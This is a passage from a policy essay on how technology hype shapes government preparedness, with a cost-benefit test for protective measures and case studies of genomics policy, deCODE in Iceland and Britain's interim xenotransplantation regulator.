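# How technology hype shapes government preparedness for transformative AI

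## What hype does to governments, and how to tell whether a state was prepared

Hype consists of promises about a technology that go well beyond the evidence and attract money and attention. Governments have encountered it with genomics, plans to transplant animal organs into people, nanotechnology and blockchain (the shared digital ledger behind Bitcoin), and now with artificial intelligence. Many people who build AI expect it to become transformative, meaning that it would change the economy and society on the scale of the industrial revolution. Others think this expectation is inflated. Officials cannot wait for this disagreement to be settled, because laws, inspectors and emergency powers take years to put in place.

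A government may spend heavily on a danger that was never likely because it believes every promise, or cut protection it was right to have because it remembers earlier disappointments. In this literature, disappointment means the fall in attention, money and trust when a technology misses its promised date or scale. Judging whether a government made either error requires some understanding of how hype works and a test that does not rely on hindsight.

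### How a promise turns into a requirement

The central finding of the sociology of expectations, a branch of science and technology studies, is that shared statements about what a technology will do change what people do now, whether or not the statements prove true. In 1948, before the field existed, the sociologist Robert Merton described the classic example, in which a prophecy that a bank will collapse can cause it to collapse. *On the economics of techno-scientific promises* (Joly, 2010) applies this reasoning to technology. Engineers learn by using a technology, other firms build products that work with it, and it gets cheaper with scale. So a technology that attracts believers early may end up better than its rivals partly because it attracted them, while rivals that nobody funds early tend to disappear. Joly's example is farm research, where genetically modified crops shut out work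 on ecological methods.

In the thesis *Promising technology*, Van Lente (1993) mainly argues that people turn promises into requirements in a repeating cycle. For example, a cycle might start with the broad promise that hydrogen cars will put an end to exhaust fumes. Funders, firms, regulators and future users take an interest and turn the promise into requirements. The fuel cell that makes electricity from hydrogen must cost no more than a set amount and last a set number of years, and somebody must build filling stations. These requirements supply the milestones by which everyone then measures progress. When the results come in, promoters strengthen, qualify or withdraw the promise, and the next round starts from the adjusted version.

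The cycle can survive a missed milestone, since backers will tolerate a shortfall for a while if earlier rounds went well. But it often ends suddenly. In *Hope Against Hype*, a study of expectations in biotechnology, Brown (2003) adopts van Lente's explanation that, as doubts grow, advocates have to promote the technology harder to keep their supporters, until the effort becomes too great and support collapses. If that is right, public confidence is a poor guide to progress and may be most misleading shortly before the collapse.

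Governments take part in this cycle. A national strategy or a large grant shows investors that the state believes the promise, which gives them one more reason to believe it too. Joly describes how a technology is first presented as one option among several and later as something a country has no choice about. Promoters usually add urgency, and in Europe the fear of lagging behind comes up repeatedly. Sometimes they also present pursuing the technology as a moral duty. In December 2004 the US Undersecretary of Commerce for Technology told a nanotechnology conference that trying to halt progress in the field would be unethical. The list of potential benefits ran from clean factories to sight for the blind.

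*Credible expectations*, a case study of the US Department of Energy's hydrogen programme, identifies three arguments that make one such promise more believable to a government than another. They are the technology's present performance and record of improvement, a path by which it could improve further, and an end target tied to something society needs. These arguments deserve very different amounts of trust. An official can check the performance record today, but the path is a forecast, and a real need is not evidence that this particular technology will meet it.

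Expectations also operate at different levels. Those about a single project, such as a clinical trial or a car model, are the least stable, because a missed date or a test result can prove them wrong. Expectations about a whole field, such as gene therapy or hydrogen transport, last longer. Broad beliefs about where society is heading, such as a future economy without fossil fuels, tend to last longest. Joly notes that nobody really tests the most general promises, though problems at lower levels can raise doubts about them. When gene therapy failed to deliver, critics, including the US Food and Drug Administration, began to question the promise of biotechnology as a whole.

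Disappointment does not always spread like that. Enthusiasm for stationary fuel cells, which stay in one place instead of driving a vehicle, peaked around 2001 and then dropped. Work on them continued largely unaffected, partly because the broader beliefs that justified them had held. In *Technological hype and disappointment*, Bakker and Budde (2012) concluded from the wider hydrogen and fuel cell hype that disappointment mostly hit places where nobody had turned high expectations into stable institutions and long-term commitments. They studied innovation, so applying their finding to safety rules is an extrapolation. Still, it seems plausible that a statute or a standing regulator is more likely than a three-year programme to outlast the enthusiasm that produced it.

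### Gartner's hype cycle

The best-known picture of hype is the "hype cycle", a chart introduced in 1995 by Jackie Fenn, an analyst at Gartner, which advises businesses on technology. It plots expectations over time. In Gartner's account, the cycle starts with an Innovation Trigger, an early breakthrough that draws publicity, often before there is a usable product. Expectations then climb to a Peak of Inflated Expectations, where a few success stories hide many failures, and drop into a Trough of Disillusionment. They recover more gradually, up a Slope of Enlightenment to a Plateau of Productivity. Gartner says the cycle often takes three to five years and that some innovations don't complete it.

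Fenn meant the chart as a warning, "an adopter beware type of message", as she said in an interview for *Managed Channels in the Wild Sea of Hype*, a chapter on how companies have learned to handle hype. Over time it became a tool for deciding when to invest, with the trough as a possible time to buy.

Scholars of technology mostly accept that hype rises and falls, but they object to treating the hype curve as a law. Bareis, Roßmann and Bordignon (2023), in *Technology hypes*, criticize its lack of empirical validation, its weak theory, and the use of its scientific look to lend authority to claims about the future. They cite Arie Rip, a scholar of science and technology, who called it a "folk theory". Shi and Herniman (2023), in *The role of expectation in innovation evolution*, raise the more basic problem that it is unclear what the vertical axis measures. The older S-curve of adoption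 counts the people who have taken up a product, whereas the hype curve plots expectation, or sometimes visibility, so researchers who test it have to pick a stand-in such as news coverage, patents or online searches. Shi and Herniman add that most of this research only confirms that hypes exist and does not explain why they rise and fall.

*Comparing technological hype cycles* (Van Lente, Spitters and Peine, 2013) is the most useful test of Gartner's hype curve for this report. It compares the hype around internet telephony (phone calls sent as data over the internet), gene therapy (treating disease by changing a patient's genes) and high-temperature superconductivity (materials that carry current without resistance at temperatures far less extreme than earlier ones needed). Van Lente, Spitters and Peine chose technologies of different types, with different kinds of users waiting for them.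 The three patterns varied a lot, whereas they should have matched, apart from their timescales, if the curve were a law. The interplay between expectations at different levels affected how well a field coped with disappointment, and Gartner's chart doesn't show that interplay.

*Hype and Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2025), however, cites a 2020 analysis of 151 emerging technologies, a much larger sample than three, in which most followed the general structure of the curve through all five stages. That is little help to a ministry dealing with a single technology, because it cannot tell whether that technology belongs with the majority. The venture capital firm Icon Ventures also reviewed two decades of Gartner's annual charts in *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Gartner Hype Cycles* and concluded that the predictions had held up "Not that well".

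In August 2024 Gartner (2024) announced that generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) was "over the Peak of Inflated Expectations". This may have been a fair reading of the mood among business customers, but the models became far more capable over the next two years. An official who took the announcement to mean that the technology itself had peaked, and that protection could therefore wait, would have misread the chart, which tracks expectations rather than technical capability.

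### Why inflated benefits bring inflated dangers

Brown argues that hype produces too much fear as well as too much optimism. "Risk and opportunity are the flip sides of hyperbolic expectations", he writes, and each inflates the other. If gene technology can redesign life, as its promoters say, it can presumably also redesign life badly. The promoter and the alarmed critic agree about how powerful the technology is, even though they disagree about whether to be glad. Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology, later coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts inflated claims and presents them as dangers. Joly similarly suggests that the wider the claims people make for an innovation, the stronger the story its opponents tell against it.

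Brown draws on cases and discussion groups in biotechnology, and neither he nor Joly measures fear against hope over time, so Brown's "in equal measure" is best read as a figure of speech. The link between hope and fear is convincing, but a frightening claim is not false just because an enthusiast's claim came first. Some powerful technologies really are dangerous, and Brown acknowledges that things might go horribly wrong.

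Brown's evidence is stronger on who is harmed when promises fail. In a discussion group he held with his colleague Mike Michael, people with Parkinson's disease described hearing about one breakthrough after another and then hearing nothing more. One of them wished that researchers would hold back general announcements until a treatment was 12 to 18 months from use. Citizens can also lose money. In Iceland, the government backed deCODE, a company that was to build a business on the nation's genetic records, and pressed for Icelanders to be able to buy its shares before they were listed. Many invested large sums, and after the listing the price fell to less than a tenth of its original value. Researchers suffer too, because funding rises sharply and then dries up, when a smaller and steadier supply might have served them better.

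Hype can mislead governments too. In 2003 Britain's health department promised £10 million over three years to revive gene therapy, and suggested that treatments could be licensed within five to ten years. Six months earlier, gene therapy trials had stopped because two patients in a French study had developed leukaemia.

Hype affects preparedness most directly through regulation, by exaggerating either benefits or dangers. Most regulators weigh present risks against future benefits. If they accept an exaggerated benefit, they will tolerate more risk than they should, and Brown thinks this happened in Britain when hopes of transplanting animal organs into people helped to justify severe experiments on primates. Exaggerated dangers draw rules and inspectors towards concerns that are "unrealistic and impracticable" and away from ordinary ones. Bareis and colleagues cite the philosopher Alfred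 Nordmann, who warned in 2007 that futuristic "tunnel visions" take attention from more pressing problems. They also cite Armin Grunwald's reply that open debate about far-off visions lets the public influence a technology while it can still be changed, which may be worth the distraction.

Officials are badly placed to sort this out because they are far from the laboratory. Brown follows a scientific result from the laboratory, where it comes with doubts and rival explanations, to the journal article, which keeps some of them, and then to the press release, which uses words like "breakthrough". At each step the promise gets grander and there is less information to judge it by. Investors at least get a warning, because US securities law gives companies an incentive to list the reasons their forecasts might not come true. Brown reproduces a January 2000 press release from the parent company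 of Celera, a firm that was racing to read the human genome, with such a list below the main story. One of the reasons given is that the company's business plan had no precedent. A minister who hears the same forecast in a meeting will probably not be given a list like this.

Brown doubts that governments can filter out the hype and act on what remains. A new technology needs bold promises to attract money and allies, so exaggeration is part of how it comes to exist, and nobody can cleanly separate that exaggeration from a forecast that will turn out to be right.

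### Promotion and protection

Hype works on both hopes and fears, so it helps to divide what a state does about a technology into promotion and protection. Promotion is whatever speeds up the technology or brings it into use, such as research funding, national strategies and pilot projects. Protection is whatever limits harm, such as rules, monitoring, emergency powers and trained staff. Preparedness is the protection a state has in place before it needs it, together with its ability to judge claims about the technology, so a government can spend billions on promotion and still be almost entirely unprepared.

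Promotion and protection are easy to confuse because the same department often does both and announces them in the same speech, but they respond differently to hype. Promotion tends to rise and fall with enthusiasm. Protection may fall during a boom if ministers fear driving firms abroad, or rise if newspapers are reporting the dangers. When disappointment follows, governments can then cut protection because the technology is out of fashion, even though people still use it. Some spending serves both purposes. A government laboratory whose scientists understand a technology can help firms develop it and tell ministers when a claim about it is nonsense.

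### A test that does not depend on hindsight

Whether a state had the right amount of protection depends on what it could have known when it decided. A state should prepare when the chance of the harm (*p*) multiplied by the loss that preparation would prevent (*L*) exceeds the cost of preparing (*C*), or *p* × *L* > *C*.

Suppose a protective programme costs 4 units of money. It cannot stop a particular harm, but it would cut the resulting loss from 200 to 100. The programme pays for itself when *p* × 100 is more than 4, where *p* is the chance of the harm, so that chance must be above 4%.

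Now suppose the best available estimate is 5%. The programme is worth 5 on average and costs 4, so the state should build it. Hype then leads officials to put the chance at 50%, which makes a far larger programme look attractive, say one that costs 30 and prevents 180 of the 200. They expect it to save 90, but at 5% it saves only 9, for a net loss of 21. The extra 26 spent beyond the modest programme adds only 4 in expected savings, so the state is over-prepared. A few years later the technology disappoints, and the officials' successors put the chance at 1%. Even the modest programme then seems to save only 1 for a cost of 4, so they cancel everything. If the chance is still 5%, the state is now under-prepared.

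The threshold also determines which disagreements matter. Someone who puts the chance at 6% and someone who puts it at 40% should both want the modest programme, so they don't need to resolve their disagreement unless someone proposes the large one. Hype does damage when it pushes an estimate across a threshold and so changes the decision.

The modest programme can be worth building even if the harm never comes. At a chance of 5%, no harm will occur 19 times out of 20, but twenty such programmes cost 80 in total and on average meet one disaster, in which they save 100. Critics who call a programme a waste because nothing happened are pointing to the outcome anyone should have expected. If the programme works by making the harm less likely, it may even be the reason nothing happened. Likewise, a harm that does occur doesn't prove that a government under-prepared if the best evidence had put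 the chance of that harm at a tenth of a percent.

A harmless outcome is evidence that the risk is lower, but it is weaker evidence than people tend to think. Suppose officials think the chance of this kind of harm is equally likely to be 8% or 2%, so their estimate is 5%. If one technology then passes without harm, the estimate should fall to about 4.9%. If the cases are independent and alike, it would take eleven harmless ones in a row to bring the estimate below the 4% threshold. People may lose faith in warnings much faster than this after one comes to nothing. Researchers call this the false-alarm effect, and whether it happens is a separate question about psychology and trust.

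The rule has to be applied to each harm separately, because a budget of the right size can go to the wrong harm, and an auditor who checked only the total would miss the mistake. Suppose the hype is all about one spectacular danger with a real chance of 0.5%, and the state spends its 4 on halving the loss of 200 it would cause. That saves 0.5 on average. The same money spent on a less dramatic harm of the same size, with a 5% chance, would have saved 5 on average. This is misdirected preparation, in which the state protects against the harm that the hype described while the real one comes from elsewhere.

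All this assumes that someone can estimate the probability, and a new technology may have no track record to base an estimate on. The rule still helps, because officials need only judge whether the probability is above or below the threshold, and rough evidence is sometimes enough for that. Where it isn't, they can choose measures that would be useful in several different futures, which is the idea behind capability-based planning. Bareis and colleagues recommend that policymakers work through scenarios so that they don't focus on a single promise. Officials can also plan for expectations to change. *Tentative governing of fuel cell innovation in a dynamic network of expectations*, a study of German policy between 1994 and 2011, distinguishes governments that react after expectations shift from those that allow for shifts when they design a measure. For protective measures, that might mean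 a small permanent staff with a budget that can grow, and a fixed date for reviewing the estimate.

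## Genomics: laws against insurance discrimination, and gaps around genetic data

The human genome is the complete set of DNA instructions in a human cell, about 3 billion letters long, and the Human Genome Project was the international effort to read it. On 26 June 2000 President Bill Clinton announced a first draft at the White House, with British prime minister Tony Blair joining by satellite. Clinton spoke alongside Francis Collins, who led the public project, and Craig Venter, who ran Celera, the company that had been racing it.

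### What governments heard in 2000

In the White House transcript *Remarks by the President, Prime Minister Tony Blair of England* (2000), Clinton said genome science would revolutionise the diagnosis, prevention and treatment of most, if not all, human diseases. He said doctors would increasingly cure Alzheimer's, Parkinson's, diabetes and cancer by attacking their genetic roots. Venter saw at least the potential to reduce cancer deaths to zero "during our lifetimes".

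Clinton gave no dates, but in a 1999 lecture Collins had described a medical appointment set in 2010. The patient, John, is an imaginary 23-year-old smoker with high cholesterol whose father died at 48. John agrees to 15 genetic tests, sends off a cheek swab and has the results within a week. According to the tests, his lifetime risk of coronary artery disease is 70%, two and a half times the normal level, and his risk of lung cancer is 40%, six times normal. His doctor can prescribe drugs suited to his genes, and John gives up smoking because of the lung cancer result.

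After the ceremony, a reporter asked when the big breakthroughs would come. Venter answered that nobody could predict which diseases would benefit first, and that the ones people care about most might take longer (White House, *White House Press Briefing*, 2000). Collins was bolder, saying that within 10 years it would be possible to offer anyone in the room a reading of their genetic risk for common illnesses such as diabetes and heart disease. He expected a "complete transformation in therapeutic medicine" in perhaps another 15 or 20 years. In *Implications of the Human Genome Project for Medical Science*, Collins and McKusick (2001) similarly told doctors that genetic prediction would reach the medical mainstream "in the next decade or so".

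### What had arrived by 2010 and by 2026

In *Has the revolution arrived?*, Collins (2010) assessed six predictions for 2010 that he had put on a slide ten years earlier. He had predicted that predictive tests would exist for a dozen conditions, that there would be ways to reduce the risk for several of them, and that many family doctors would begin to practise genetic medicine. He had also predicted that genetic testing of embryos before implantation would be widely available and fiercely debated, that the United States would ban genetic discrimination, and that access to genetic medicine would remain unequal. He judged that all six had come true, with caveats.

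That verdict is fair to the list, but the list was much more modest than the story about John. A dozen tests could exist without most patients ever taking one, and Collins conceded that the project had "not yet directly affected the health care of most individuals". This was because most of the hundreds of variants found by comparing the DNA of people with and without common diseases had weak effects. Together they accounted for only a small part of inherited risk, so no laboratory could have given John a trustworthy figure of 70%. In August 2010 Collins himself said that many early predictions had been prematurely hyped, as Stabroek News' *Ten years on, genomic revolution only just starting* (2010) reported.

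In 2026, appointments like John's are still not routine in England. *Genomic medicine pilot programmes to start from 'early 2027', says NHS England* (Bone, 2026) describes pilots that the National Health Service (NHS) will phase in across the country. They cover cardiovascular disease and pharmacogenomics, which means choosing drugs to suit a patient's genes. Both were supposed to be part of John's care in 2010.

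Progress has been faster where a single gene has a large effect. In July 2026 the Department of Health and Social Care's *Every baby in England to get life-saving genetic test from birth* (2026) announced screening of all newborns for spinal muscular atrophy, a muscle-wasting disease. Some cancers fit the same pattern. Collins's *A genome story* (2010) described crizotinib, a lung cancer drug that worked only in the roughly 5% of patients whose tumours carried a particular genetic change. About three-quarters of those patients responded.

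### Britain's white paper of 2003

Three years after the ceremony, the British government published a white paper, a formal statement of policy, called *Our Inheritance, Our Future*. The health secretary, John Reid, told the House of Commons that the country stood on the threshold of a revolution in health care (Hansard, 2003). He promised an extra £50 million for England over three years, including £18 million to upgrade genetics laboratories and more than £7 million to bring genetics into ordinary services such as cancer care.

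Gene therapy received £2.5 million over five years for cystic fibrosis, £3 million for other single-gene disorders and £4 million for production facilities. The £9.5 million total is close to the £10 million that Brown criticised for coming so soon after the leukaemia cases in the French trial. A serious side effect is also a reason to do more research, though the timing looks bad. The suggestion that treatments could be licensed within five to ten years was harder to defend, given what the trial had just shown.

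The British government talked up genetics as a revolution, but £50 million was not much to spend on one, as some scientists said that week. Times Higher Education's *£50m boost for genetics 'too small'* (2003) reported that at most £11.5 million of it was for new research. The opposition's health spokesman, Liam Fox, who was a doctor, warned Reid against exaggerating the power of genetics, especially in its early years. He said very few single genes would ever predict with certainty that someone would fall ill. Reid agreed entirely.

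Gene therapy eventually worked for some children. UKRI's *MRC-funded discovery science underpins gene therapy cures* describes the first child in the UK to receive gene therapy for metachromatic leukodystrophy, an inherited disease that usually kills children between ages five and eight. The NHS announced the treatment in February 2023, when the child was 19 months old. Great Ormond Street Hospital's *Landmark gene therapy study shows safety for children* describes a boy who had gene therapy at five months old and was thriving at age nine.

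### Iceland and deCODE

Iceland's government went much further in backing a single company. Kari Stefansson, a former Harvard professor, founded deCODE in 1996 to look for disease genes by linking Icelanders' family trees, medical records and blood samples. According to Stanford Law School's *Amgen Buys DeCODE* (2012), parliament approved a national health database in December 1998, and in January 2000 the government licensed deCODE to run it. The law presumed that citizens consented to having their records included unless they opted out, which children and the dead could not do. Giving blood was voluntary, and CBS News reported 80,000 donors.

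Medical ethicists abroad objected to the database, and Icelandic opponents formed a group called Mannvernd to fight it. Their concerns were consent and privacy, but the first people to suffer serious harm were savers.

Before deCODE listed on Nasdaq in July 2000, its shares traded on Iceland's unregulated "grey market". According to ISIS's *Recoding Life Project*, the state's banks bought shares in this market, encouraged journalists and others to spread good news about the company, and then resold the shares to the public as the price rose. Mail & Guardian's *Iceland's Decode bubble bursts* (2002) reports that majority state-owned banks also advised customers to buy and lent money to those who couldn't afford it. One buyer, Hinrik Jonsson, a furniture maker disabled by brain damage, put part of his accident compensation into deCODE at $56 a share and sold at just under $6. The price had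 peaked at $65, and by October 2002 it was about $2.

Stefansson rejected the blame, saying that politicians had insisted Icelanders share in the profits and that he had always warned people not to buy unless they could bear some losses. Technology shares were falling everywhere, and deCODE did produce respected science, including a gene linked to schizophrenia. But ministers had appeared beside him whenever they could, and after the share price collapsed the government pushed through a law allowing it to guarantee a $200 million bond for the company. By then deCODE had not begun to digitise the medical records that had caused the argument. Icelanders needed ordinary investor protection that required no knowledge of genetics, such as a regulator for the grey market and a rule against state banks selling shares they had helped to promote.

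### The protection built early

The Human Genome Project set aside part of its budget for ELSI, a research programme on the ethical, legal and social implications of genetics. ELSI and related workshops looked especially closely at the danger that an insurer or employer would turn away a healthy person whose genes suggested future illness. The Clinton administration based its call for a federal law against such discrimination mainly on their recommendations.

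The case for such a law did not depend on showing that many people had already been harmed. The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 protected people in group health plans but left gaps for those who bought their own insurance. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission said in 1995 that disability law covered genetic discrimination at work, but by mid-1999 it had received no such claims. Discrimination may have been rare, few people may have been tested yet, or those turned away may not have known why.

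A second reason to act was that people who fear for their job or insurance may refuse tests and stay out of research. Venter told the White House audience that new laws were critical for getting the full medical benefit from genome discoveries, and cited a poll from that morning in which 46% of Americans expected the project's impact to be negative. Promoters of the technology therefore wanted these laws, which probably helped their chances of passing. Even so, Congress did not pass the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act until 2008.

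Britain was in a different position because the NHS treats everyone regardless of risk. Reid argued that genetics strengthened the case for the NHS, since private insurance might produce a "genetic underclass" that could not pay for care. The government had already introduced a moratorium on insurers' use of genetic test results. It also accepted a proposal from the Human Genetics Commission, an advisory body set up in 1999, to make testing someone's DNA without consent a crime. Evan Harris, the Liberal Democrat spokesman, said a voluntary moratorium was not enough, because being refused other kinds of insurance could also seriously damage someone's life.

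### 23andMe and the question of who holds the data

In the year Congress passed its Act, *Time* magazine named 23andMe the innovation of the year for its DNA tests, which it sells directly to the public, according to Fortune's *The great DNA letdown* (2010). Collins took such tests and found the results "rather riveting", even though many of the predictions had limited medical value. A company can build a very large genetic database from hundreds of thousands of curious customers, even if none of them is ill.

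In 2023 the company suffered a data breach, and in 2025 it went bankrupt and its customers' data went up for sale. A law against discrimination does little about either event, because it restricts how insurers and employers may use genetic information, not how well a company must protect its database or what a buyer may do with the data. The damage is hard to value in money, since customers can't replace a genome as they would a stolen password, and a genome also reveals information about relatives who never took a test.

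Governments had some warning of similar problems. Clinton said in 2000 that genetic discoveries must never "pry open the doors of privacy". In the 2003 debate Harris raised home testing kits and said the white paper did not deal with them, though the BBC had suggested that morning that it would restrict their sale. But he was worried about vulnerable people getting results without advice. ELSI's task force on testing was similarly worried that companies would sell tests before anyone had properly validated them, and neither was talking about hackers or insolvency.

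The best precedent for anyone writing rules for consumer genetics after 2012 was deCODE, which had collected a population's DNA on a wave of enthusiasm. By late 2002 it had genetic samples from tens of thousands of people, and its market value had dropped below the cash it held, which made it a likely takeover target. Amgen, an American drug company, bought it in 2012.

### Sequencing every newborn

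The 2003 white paper also raised the idea of profiling every baby's genes. The Independent reported at the time that ministers had asked the Human Genetics Commission to consider screening all newborns and storing their profiles to guide later care. The commission and the National Screening Committee responded in a 2005 joint report, *Profiling the newborn*. According to a summary by PET, a British charity that publishes news on genetics, the report found that routine profiling was unlikely to be affordable for at least 20 years and should be reconsidered in five. The report also warned of discrimination in work, insurance and education, and called for safeguards against misuse before any population-wide scheme began. At the launch, the commission's chair, Helena Kennedy, spoke of "important ethical, legal and social barriers", according to The Register's *UK commission rejects infant DNA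 profiling* (2005).

Twenty years later, in 2025, the government returned to the idea. PET's *NHS ten year plan includes ambition to offer genome sequencing* quotes the new health plan's "longer-term ambition to make genomic sequencing at birth universal". The Independent's *NHS plan for all babies to undergo genome sequencing after birth* put the investment in DNA technology at £650 million and said the health secretary, Wes Streeting, hoped to "leapfrog" disease by predicting and preventing it. The ambition is based on the Generation Study, which is sequencing 100,000 newborns. Genomics England's *Building the future of personalised preventative care* says that parents must consent and that the study looks for more than 200 rare conditions that appear in the first few years of life, benefit from early detection and can be treated on the NHS.

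This is a narrower and better-founded test than the one the commission turned down. The 2005 debate was largely about the risk of common illnesses such as heart disease. Helen Wallace of the pressure group GeneWatch UK objected that genes predict most illnesses poorly, so most children would get misleading information. Her objection is much weaker against screening for rare, treatable conditions. The study has already found some, including the eye cancer reported in Genomics England's *Baby with rare eye cancer diagnosed and receiving lifechanging treatment earlier*. Her objection would apply again if a universal programme drifted back to predicting common disease, and Streeting's "leapfrog" makes it sound as if it would. PHG Foundation's *Personalised health* (2025) cautioned that the NHS should use genomics only where it helps. Delange's *Population studies are key to safe newborn genome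 screening* (October 2026) argued that large population studies are needed first, to understand the risks and design the programme.

Progress on the commission's conditions has therefore been uneven. Sequencing has become far cheaper, and the Generation Study is testing whether results help babies. Protection against misuse is still up to ministers, and a successful medical trial cannot provide it on its own. That protection matters more for a whole generation than for a firm's customers, because a baby cannot consent and will live with the record for decades.

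### Did the slow benefits vindicate the promises?

Defenders of the early forecasts have a good reply to the disappointment of 2010. Collins cited what he called the First Law of Technology, that people overestimate the short-term effects of a new technology and underestimate the long-term ones. By his account, the first human genome cost about $400 million to sequence, and by 2010 one cost $9,500. He had spent years searching for the cystic fibrosis gene, an effort that cost an estimated $50 million in all, and he thought a good graduate student could by then repeat it in a few days. Cheap sequencing later let laboratories track changes in the Covid-19 virus. Nobody at the White House had emphasized that use, which may have been worth more than several of the cures they promised.

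The reply supports public spending on sequencing better than it supports the forecasts. A "law" that puts the benefits in an unspecified long run can be used to excuse any missed date. Collins correctly told Big Think that nobody who understood the path from discovery to treatment could have promised to overturn medicine in a year or two. But his own forecasts were 10 years for risk prediction and another 15 or 20 for new treatments, and officials plan budgets and training around dates like those.

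Timothy Caulfield, a Canadian law professor, made the best-known argument against this kind of talk in 2002. "Too much 'genohype' hurts everyone", he wrote, in a passage that Brown quotes. He feared that exaggerated short-term hopes would obscure the value of basic science, and that the public would stop listening and withdraw its support. So far that looks too pessimistic, at least in England, where the government has made genome sequencing central to its health plan and is recruiting parents for a study of 100,000 babies. Caulfield also thought hype produced a polarised ethical debate that was out of touch with the practical science, and this complaint has held up better. In 2003 the Commons discussed a future genetic super-class and underclass, while the practical question of what happens to a testing company's files got little attention.

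### Whether the states were prepared

A ban on genetic discrimination imposes little burden and reassures people who might otherwise avoid useful tests, so it is worth having even if widespread discrimination is unlikely. The United States therefore did not over-prepare by passing the Act, even if few people ever sue under it, and it probably acted a little late. Britain's moratorium was sensible for the same reasons and imposed even less of a burden, though Harris was right that a voluntary arrangement is easier to abandon than a statute.

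For genetic databases, both the chance of harm and the size of the loss were harder to estimate, but companies fail fairly often, and by 2002 deCODE had shown how quickly a genetic database company could lose its value. Rules on security, deletion and the transfer of samples to a buyer would have cost far less than a national research programme, and governments were under-prepared without them. The discrimination law may have drawn attention away from protecting data, since ministers could cite it as proof that they had dealt with the ethics of genetics. But it did not take money from data protection, so this is only partly a case of misdirected preparation.

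Iceland did worst. Its government endorsed one company's promises, and its banks sold that company's shares to people who trusted them. Almost no one assessed the company's claims independently. Many of the citizens who lost money had also given blood samples.

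## Animal organ transplants: a British regulator opened in 1997 and closed in 2006

When a British company promised organs from pigs, the government appointed experts to examine the claims, which Iceland had not done for deCODE. The technology, xenotransplantation, moves living cells, tissues or organs from one species into another. It is appealing because human donors are scarce. Between 400 and 500 people on British waiting lists still die each year for lack of an organ, according to ISOU (2025), the report of an expert group under the Implementation Steering Group for Organ Utilisation.

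### Trials by 1996

The human immune system destroys an ordinary pig organ very quickly, a reaction called hyperacute rejection. In December 1992 Imutran, a small company in Cambridge, produced Astrid, the first pig to carry human genetic material meant to prevent this reaction. About eighteen months later the company suggested that such pigs might be ready for human trials by 1996, according to Frontline's *the business of xenotransplantation*, a companion page to an American television documentary. In early 1996 an analyst at the investment firm Salomon Brothers projected a $6 billion market in such organs by 2010.

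The forecast went well beyond the evidence. Imutran replaced the hearts of ten monkeys with pig hearts, and two of the monkeys lived for more than 60 days. *Islet Xeno/transplantation and the risk of contagion* quotes a journalist who called this the most exciting breakthrough since the first human heart transplant. Imutran's backer, the Swiss drug company Sandoz, also had a commercial reason for optimism, because it made much of its profit from an anti-rejection drug and patients with pig organs would need drugs like that. Sandoz bought Imutran outright and in 1996 became part of Novartis.

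Officials worried that transplants could infect patients with pig viruses. Some of these, called porcine endogenous retroviruses (PERVs), are part of the pig's own DNA, so clean housing cannot get rid of them. If one adapted to a patient, it might spread to people who had never agreed to any risk. Brown's point that inflated hopes inflate fears applies only partly here, because even a failed transplant could pass on a virus.

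### An interim authority with no statute

On 16 January 1997 the health secretary, Stephen Dorrell, announced the UK Xenotransplantation Interim Regulatory Authority (UKXIRA). The announcement followed two ethics reports, one from a government advisory group and the other the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Animal-to-Human Transplants* (1996). According to Hansard, Dorrell told Parliament that the authority would regulate the field until a suitable opportunity for legislation arose. Parliament passed no such law before the authority closed in 2006.

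UKXIRA's formal job was to advise health ministers on whether xenotransplantation was safe and effective enough for people, and whether particular applications should go ahead. It was also a single point of contact for the departments involved. The Home Office, for instance, controlled the animal experiments, and the agriculture ministry had to consider whether pigs bred for the work might enter the food chain.

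*The Regulation of Hybrids and Chimeras in the UK* explains that the regulator's decisions did not bind anyone directly, and that the health department's guidance applied only within the NHS. The guidance still had considerable force there because NHS doctors' contracts require them to follow NHS policy, but a private clinic would have been harder to stop.

In 1998 Dorrell's successor, Frank Dobson, published the procedures for applying to UKXIRA. The trade news service BioWorld reported that UKXIRA would consider each application separately and would have to weigh animal welfare, and that the government would ban the use of chimpanzees, gorillas and orangutans as sources. Both the companies and the people worried about infection had asked for a regulator with statutory backing. Dobson said the government was ready to legislate "if that becomes necessary".

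A UKXIRA steering group drafted conditions requiring patients to promise never to have children or give blood, use barrier contraception for life, and accept monitoring of their current and future sexual partners, according to PET's *UK's first xenotransplantation license imminent*. These terms show how seriously the group took the virus risk, but they would have been hard to enforce for decades. A patient with a pig heart could not simply leave, as in an ordinary drug trial, because they would remain a possible source of infection.

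Companies sent in only four applications between 1998 and 2003. UKXIRA approved none, mostly because they lacked enough information, according to Wright's *Book Review* (2006) of *Xenotransplantation*, by Sheila McLean and Laura Williamson. Imutran planned to start by connecting a patient to a pig liver outside the body while doctors looked for a human donor. The company said it would apply only when it was confident about the science and the safety.

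The health department also commissioned three reviews on UKXIRA's behalf. The reviews on infection and physiology came out in 2001 and 2002, and the infection review raised the possibility of a new human epidemic or pandemic. McLean, who had been a member of UKXIRA, wrote the third, on law and ethics. According to Hansard, a minister told Parliament in July 2003 that the government had no plans to publish that review in full, though McLean was free to do so.

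### What its members had believed

*A Sociology of Expectations* (Brown and Michael, 2003) reports interviews in which people from the field looked back at their earlier hopes. A government regulator recalled that whole-organ transplants "did seem to be just round the corner", with only hyperacute rejection left to solve. A kidney surgeon remembered talk of "clinical trials next week" and admitted that many colleagues had not seen how long it would take. Brown identifies both as UKXIRA members and quotes a third, who thought people had played down the harm to macaques and grossly overestimated the benefits.

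According to the regulator, the authority had a transplant surgeon because everyone expected whole organs, but it had no neurologists or neurosurgeons. Yet by 1996 the American company Diacrin already had permission from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to put pig cells into patients, and it later tested them for Parkinson's disease and stroke. PET's *First xenotransplantation trials within a year* reported that two companies had applied in Britain to test modified tissues. This was a mild case of misdirected preparation, since the hype about organs had influenced which experts the government appointed.

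Brown and Michael collected these memories after the field had collapsed, and they warn that people tend to rewrite old expectations to fit what happened. The surgeon admitted to "being wise after the event". The belief also did less damage than one might expect. The authority included people who expected success, but it turned down every application because applicants had to supply evidence whatever the members hoped. It may be easier to design a rule that requires evidence than to find officials who are immune to hype.

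### The collapse, and a quiet closure

A commercial researcher told Brown and Michael that people had expected pig organs to behave like human transplants once hyperacute rejection was solved, but other immune reactions got in the way. In September 2000 Novartis announced that it would merge Imutran into a new Boston company, Immerge BioTherapeutics. *Novartis Pharma AG and BioTransplant create new Xenotransplantation Research Company* gives Novartis's share as 67%, with the rest going to its American partner, BioTransplant.

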